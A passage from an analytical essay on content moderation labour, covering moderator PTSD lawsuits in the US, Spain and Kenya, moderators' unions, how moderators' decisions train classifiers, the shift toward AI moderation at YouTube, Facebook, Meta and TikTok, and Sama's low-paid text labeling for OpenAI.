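*The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) examined another possible cause, the strain of judging each image. Across three experiments, judging the images did not add to the harm, and in one experiment people who only looked at them had a larger rise in negative mood than those who judged them. However, the participants did not have the responsibility for real users that Green felt she had.

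### Lawsuits in the United States and Spain

In late 2016 two Microsoft employees sued the company in Washington State over the effects of moderation work. Microsoft disputed their claims. Roberts, commenting as an outsider, told UCLA that both employees were on total disability, and she described ruined marriages and difficulty caring for children. She credited companies with taking the problem seriously, but said that the industry was taking the reward and "almost none of the responsibility".

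Selena Scola, who had moderated for Facebook through a contracting firm, sued Facebook in California in 2018, saying that the work had given her PTSD. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million. The settlement in *Scola v. Facebook* covered about 11,250 current and former moderators who had worked for its outside firms in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida since 2015. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more for treatment and damages, up to $50,000. An equal split would have been about $4,600 a person before legal fees.

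Facebook also promised to mute videos by default and show them in black and white, and to give moderators who regularly saw graphic content weekly individual sessions with a licensed professional. It thanked moderators for their work and promised further support, but did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement included two remedies that the MegaTech moderators had talked about, silent viewing and proper access to counselling. It did not cover moderators outside the four states, including those in Manila.

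A settlement leaves open whether the work caused the illness, but Spence and DeMarco note that a Spanish court ruled a Facebook moderator's mental trauma was work-related. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), doctors at a Barcelona hospital separately describe an internet moderator with PTSD, though a single case cannot show how common the condition is among moderators.

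### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022. He accused them of exploiting moderators and of dismissing him for trying to organise his colleagues. After Sama decided to stop moderating for Meta, more than 180 moderators brought a second case in 2023. They said they had lost their jobs unlawfully and that the firm taking over the work had refused to hire them.

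In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on medical evidence from the second case. 144 of the moderators had volunteered to be assessed by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, who diagnosed all of them with PTSD and rated the symptoms as severe or extremely severe in 81%. Most had left the job at least a year earlier, which is consistent with Roberts's argument about delayed harm.

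The rate of diagnosis was far higher than in Seattle, where interviewers diagnosed one moderator in 19. The Kenyan moderators were suing their former employers and had volunteered for assessment, so their diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators in general. They had also worked under harsher conditions and then lost their jobs. Kanyanya's reports are serious evidence about those 144 people. Finding out how much of their illness came from the videos would require an independent examination and some knowledge of their health before they joined Sama.

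Meta and Sama declined to discuss the claims while the case was in court. Meta said it required its contractors to provide counselling, round-the-clock support and private healthcare, and that moderators could blur images, mute sound and view material in black and white. It had also argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed the cases to proceed. When the *Guardian* published the diagnoses three months later, no court had decided whether the companies were liable for the moderators' injuries.

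### Moderators organise

In May 2023, while the lawsuits were under way, more than 150 moderators in Nairobi who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form an African moderators' union.

Unions from countries including Kenya, Turkey, Colombia and the Philippines launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi in April 2025, with support from the international federation UNI Global Union. They want living wages, limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, and better mental health care. They also want technology companies to accept responsibility for moderators hired through contractors and to recognise their right to bargain collectively.

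The *Scola* settlement protected moderators in four American states, but companies could send the same work elsewhere. An international alliance could address this weakness, but it still has to get the platforms to negotiate, and they can move a contract when workers in one place become expensive or troublesome.

Since 2014, Roberts had been describing the contracts, secrecy and isolation that the alliance opposes. Her faculty profile mentions work as an expert witness, but there is no documented link between her and the *Scola* case, the Kenyan lawsuits or the founding of the alliance.

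## From moderating posts to training AI

When a MegaTech moderator pressed a hot key to remove a video, that decision could also help train software. Roberts told The Verge in 2019 that platforms were capturing moderators' decisions to train the tools meant to replace them.

### How a decision becomes training data

Suppose a platform bans videos that praise a terrorist group. A moderator checks a flagged video against the rule and removes it. The platform stores the decision with the video as a label, "praises terrorism". Other moderators label thousands more videos, including many they leave up.

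Engineers use these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier scores each video from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. During training, a procedure compares the score with the moderator's label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the difference. Engineers keep some labeled videos out of training so they can test the classifier on new examples.

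The platform might then remove everything that scores above 0.95, leave up everything below 0.2 and send the rest to moderators. Their decisions on these uncertain cases become new labels, and successful appeals show where the classifier went wrong. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes such a loop, in which software flags videos and human reviewers both check and train the software. Every quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that the software flagged.

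The choice of threshold determines which mistakes the platform makes. Suppose 1,000 videos score above 0.9, and 950 break the rules. Another 1,000 score between 0.6 and 0.9, and 600 of those break the rules. If the platform keeps the same classifier but lowers its removal threshold from 0.9 to 0.6, it catches 600 more bad videos but also removes 400 more harmless ones.

A classifier can also learn the moderators' mistakes. MegaTech kept gory footage from Syria and removed similar footage from Mexico. A classifier trained on those decisions, without SecPol's reasons for them, might use spoken Spanish as a signal for removal. Random slips matter less because they partly cancel out across many moderators, so a classifier can become more accurate than the typical moderator who trained it while still repeating the errors that most of them share.

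Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need fewer labels for each rule because they can apply a written policy to a post. Dave Willner, who used to work at Facebook, discusses this approach in Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*. He and a colleague were using off-the-shelf models and training smaller ones. People still have to write the policy and decide the right answers for testing the model.

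### "Your AI Is a Human"

In "Your AI Is a Human", a chapter of the essay collection *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), Roberts argues that systems sold as automatic depend on hidden human labor. Amazon had been fairly open about this in its pitch for Mechanical Turk, which Roberts quoted in her dissertation. The company said people still did many things better than computers, such as identifying objects in a photo. But users of a finished product rarely learn that anyone did such work.

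Roberts thinks this affects users as well as workers. In *The human labor behind AI chatbots and other smart tools* (McCarty Carino, 2023), an interview for the US radio programme Marketplace, she said that people who don't know about the labor cannot fully appreciate it or understand the limits of the tools.

Her argument explains well how companies build classifiers, but it is less useful for judging how many people a system needs once it works. New slang, scams and wars require new labels, but a platform might need 100 people or 10,000 to produce them. Roberts told McCarty Carino that industry figures had assured her for years that AI would soon eliminate moderation work, but that the number of people doing "work like this" was instead growing exponentially. She was counting data labelers along with moderators and gave no numbers, so her answer does not show what would happen to the moderators.

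### What happened when the moderators went home

In her 2014 dissertation, Roberts wrote that software alone could not decide what to allow and that "the vast majority" of content, especially images and video, required human intervention. She considered automatic image recognition technically and financially infeasible for sites with large numbers of uploads.

The pandemic tested this claim. On 16 March 2020, about three days after Metro Manila went into quarantine, Facebook announced that it would send its moderators home and rely more on AI. Roberts explained that week in *Digital Humanity* (2020) that privacy agreements and secure computer systems kept many moderators from working at home. She predicted that the platforms would rather remove too much than let their sites fill with rubbish, because they had brands to protect and laws to obey. In April, she warned in Slate's *Fewer Humans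 Are Moderating Facebook Content. That’s Worrying* (2020) that blunt automated tools would harm political advocacy and footage from war zones most.

YouTube chose to remove too much, saying it wanted to protect its users and knew it would take down some harmless videos. Between April and June it removed nearly 11 million videos, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled.

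Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos. The share of successful appeals doubled from 25% to 50%. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals and were probably more likely to appeal when they had a good case, so the 50% rate doesn't show that half of all removals were wrong. YouTube had also deliberately accepted less accuracy, so the figures don't show the software at its best. YouTube later brought back human moderators, according to YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators*. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said that computers lacked people's grasp of cultural context.

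Facebook's results varied by subject. It acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech between April and June, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, credited better software, especially in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. But action on suicide and self-injury content, which Facebook relied heavily on people to review, fell from 1.7 million pieces to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*. On Instagram, which Facebook owns, removals of such content then rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million in the third quarter, according to Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*. By then Facebook had brought back some reviewers and improved its software, so the rebound cannot be credited to either change alone.

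Facebook also said that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found 95% before any user reported it. VentureBeat's *Facebook claims it proactively detected 95% of hate speech removed* puts that share at zero four years earlier. This is impressive progress on a category that MegaTech had kept for its Californian moderators. But the percentage leaves out hate speech that Facebook never found and does not show whether a person made the final decision. Facebook offered few appeals that quarter, so outsiders had little way to tell how many of the extra removals were mistakes.

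### Replacing moderators in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk. The company said at the time that automation took down about 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside firms for moderation. The new systems were better at catching scams, celebrity impersonators and sexual solicitation, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, and that the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff.

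In November Meta said that its latest AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. But Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been "a mess", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Some teams had shrunk to half their former size.

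Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in languages with less training data. The staff cuts could also have made appeals worse even if the AI's first decisions improved. Results for each language would help settle the matter, since an average can hide a serious failure in a small country.

Job losses are a less reliable measure of what AI can do. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes sacked moderators fighting the company's decision. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, but that the platforms moved some of the work elsewhere. A platform can also need fewer moderators because it has decided to moderate less. In 404 Media's *Has Facebook Stopped Trying?*, Roberts said platforms were testing "How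 little content moderation can we get away with?"

Software can take a larger share of the work without leaving people less to do. In 2014 YouTube received 100 hours of video a minute, or 144,000 hours a day. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, a 2022 interview from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts it at 720,000 hours a day. If the number of items needing review had also grown fivefold, software could have made 80% of the decisions and still left people as many as before. The cuts at Meta suggest that automation there has now outpaced the growth in items needing review.

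The "vast majority" part of Roberts's 2014 claim is therefore out of date, as is her view that image recognition was impractical on large sites. But software still does not run moderation alone. Meta says people will handle account appeals and reports to law enforcement, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports that human experts will also design the AI systems.

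In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said it wants AI to take over "repetitive reviews of graphic content". That could spare moderators the build-up of images that wore down Max Breen. But the remaining moderators may face a harder mix of cases, as those in California did after MegaTech sent the easy videos to India.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Sama, the firm that moderated for Facebook in Nairobi, had also labeled text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers, in three teams, labeled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech.

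OpenAI needed the labels for a classifier that could keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers and the training data for later models. The workers followed much the same steps as moderators on a social media platform, except that their decisions did not remove anyone's posts.

Workers told *Time* they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Some passages were longer than 1,000 words. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. One man described recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. Workers also said counselling was rare and did not help.

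Sama disputed much of this. It said that the target was 70 passages a shift, that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders.

OpenAI said that filtering harmful material was a necessary step in making AI safer, that it had set no productivity targets, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Roberts described a similar arrangement in social media moderation, where a platform can leave the outsourcing firm to answer for working conditions. Even by Sama's own figures, the top wage was less than a third of the hourly rate OpenAI paid.

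Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project to collect sexual and violent images, some of which were illegal under US law. Sama said OpenAI had sent additional instructions after work began that mentioned illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication.

Two months after the *Time* story, Roberts cited it to McCarty Carino and called data labeling "content moderation before the fact", in both the work and its conditions. The description closely fits Sama's OpenAI project, but much data labeling is very different.

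### How similar are the jobs?

Many data workers never see anything disturbing. McCarty Carino's report mentions a centre in China where people marked bicycles, pedestrians and pushchairs in street scenes for self-driving cars. Some companies now hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult questions or grade a model's answers. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average.

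| Work | Pay | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating for Facebook through an outside firm, US, 2019 | At least $18 an hour promised, and $20 or $22 in costlier cities | Often disturbing |
| Labeling text for OpenAI at Sama, Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 an hour according to workers; up to $3.74 according to Sama | Sexual, violent and hateful |
| Labeling street scenes, China | About $11,000 a year plus commission, twice the provincial average | Ordinary |
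| Specialist work through Mercor, 2025 | More than $85 an hour on average | Mostly professional questions |

Jobs that involve ordinary material can still have low pay and poor benefits. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. They earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

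Two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Most (87%) said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Like the quotas in Manila, these time estimates let an employer control the work one item at a time. They can also lead to bad labels, so AI companies have their own reason to care about them.

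A union's survey may attract people with grievances, and 160 respondents cannot represent all US data workers. The study is better evidence that insecure data work exists in the United States than of how common it is. The workers also feared that non-disclosure agreements could stop them from speaking out together.

The Data Workers' Inquiry trains data workers to investigate their own workplaces. By March 2026 it listed inquiries by 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. Roukaya al-Hammada reported on Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon. Alexis Chávez described how Mechanical Turk pays some workers in gift cards, and Mophat Okinyi examined what happened when the labeling site Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Participants know their workplaces in a way that Roberts could not, but the project does not measure how widespread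 the problems are.

It also shows that moderators and labelers can be the same people. Wilington Shitawa drew on jobs at Sama and Cloud Factory for a comic about data work, and Richard Mathenge made a documentary about how conditions at Sama led to the African moderators' union. Joan Kinyua's contribution describes a partnership with the Data Labelers Association, which organises data workers in Kenya. The strongest link between the two debates is therefore that the same firm in Nairobi hired people for both jobs, and some of them went on to organise together.

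### Evidence of Roberts's influence

Other writers have used Roberts's work mainly as evidence about moderation. Sylvain (2019) cites her in *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, for the point that most moderation needs people with cultural knowledge and judgement, a claim that is weaker now than when he cited it. A report on moderation by New York University's Stern business school names her in its acknowledgments, which shows only that she helped its writers. Journalists at The Verge, 404 Media and Marketplace have asked her to explain automation, staff cuts and data labeling.

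The clearest sign that people connect her book with AI work is a podcast reading list, which is modest evidence. The list for Computer Says Maybe's *The Human in the Loop*, an episode about the AI supply chain, includes *Behind the Screen* and *Time*'s story about OpenAI. This shows that the podcast's makers thought the book was relevant, but not that it led anyone to investigate data labeling. In the OpenAI case, the documented influence is that of Perrigo's reporting on Roberts's work, not the reverse.

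Roberts was also not the first to study this kind of hidden work. Her dissertation drew on research about Mechanical Turk by Joel Ross and colleagues, Panos Ipeirotis, and Lilly Irani and Six Silberman. Irani and Silberman had built Turkopticon, a tool that let workers rate the people who gave them tasks, and had written about workers' invisibility before Roberts finished her dissertation. She added a detailed account of moderation as a job, across workplaces that earlier studies of Mechanical Turk had not covered.

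Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri published *Ghost Work* in 2019, the same year as Roberts's book. They studied people in the United States and India who did small online tasks, including training AI, that kept apparently automatic services running. The two books reached similar conclusions from different groups of workers, and given their timing, neither is likely to have depended on the other. The title of *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* resembles Gray and Suri's phrase more than any of Roberts's, but a title is weak evidence of influence.

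Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that AI depends on data work that is largely unrecognised and underpaid. In her March 2020 article, Roberts had recommended an interview with him about small online tasks in France.

Unions and legislators have taken up problems that Roberts described early, but they had other sources too. The moderators who formed unions knew the job firsthand. The Digital Services Act's reporting rules address some of the secrecy she criticised, but that alone does not show that lawmakers got the idea from her.
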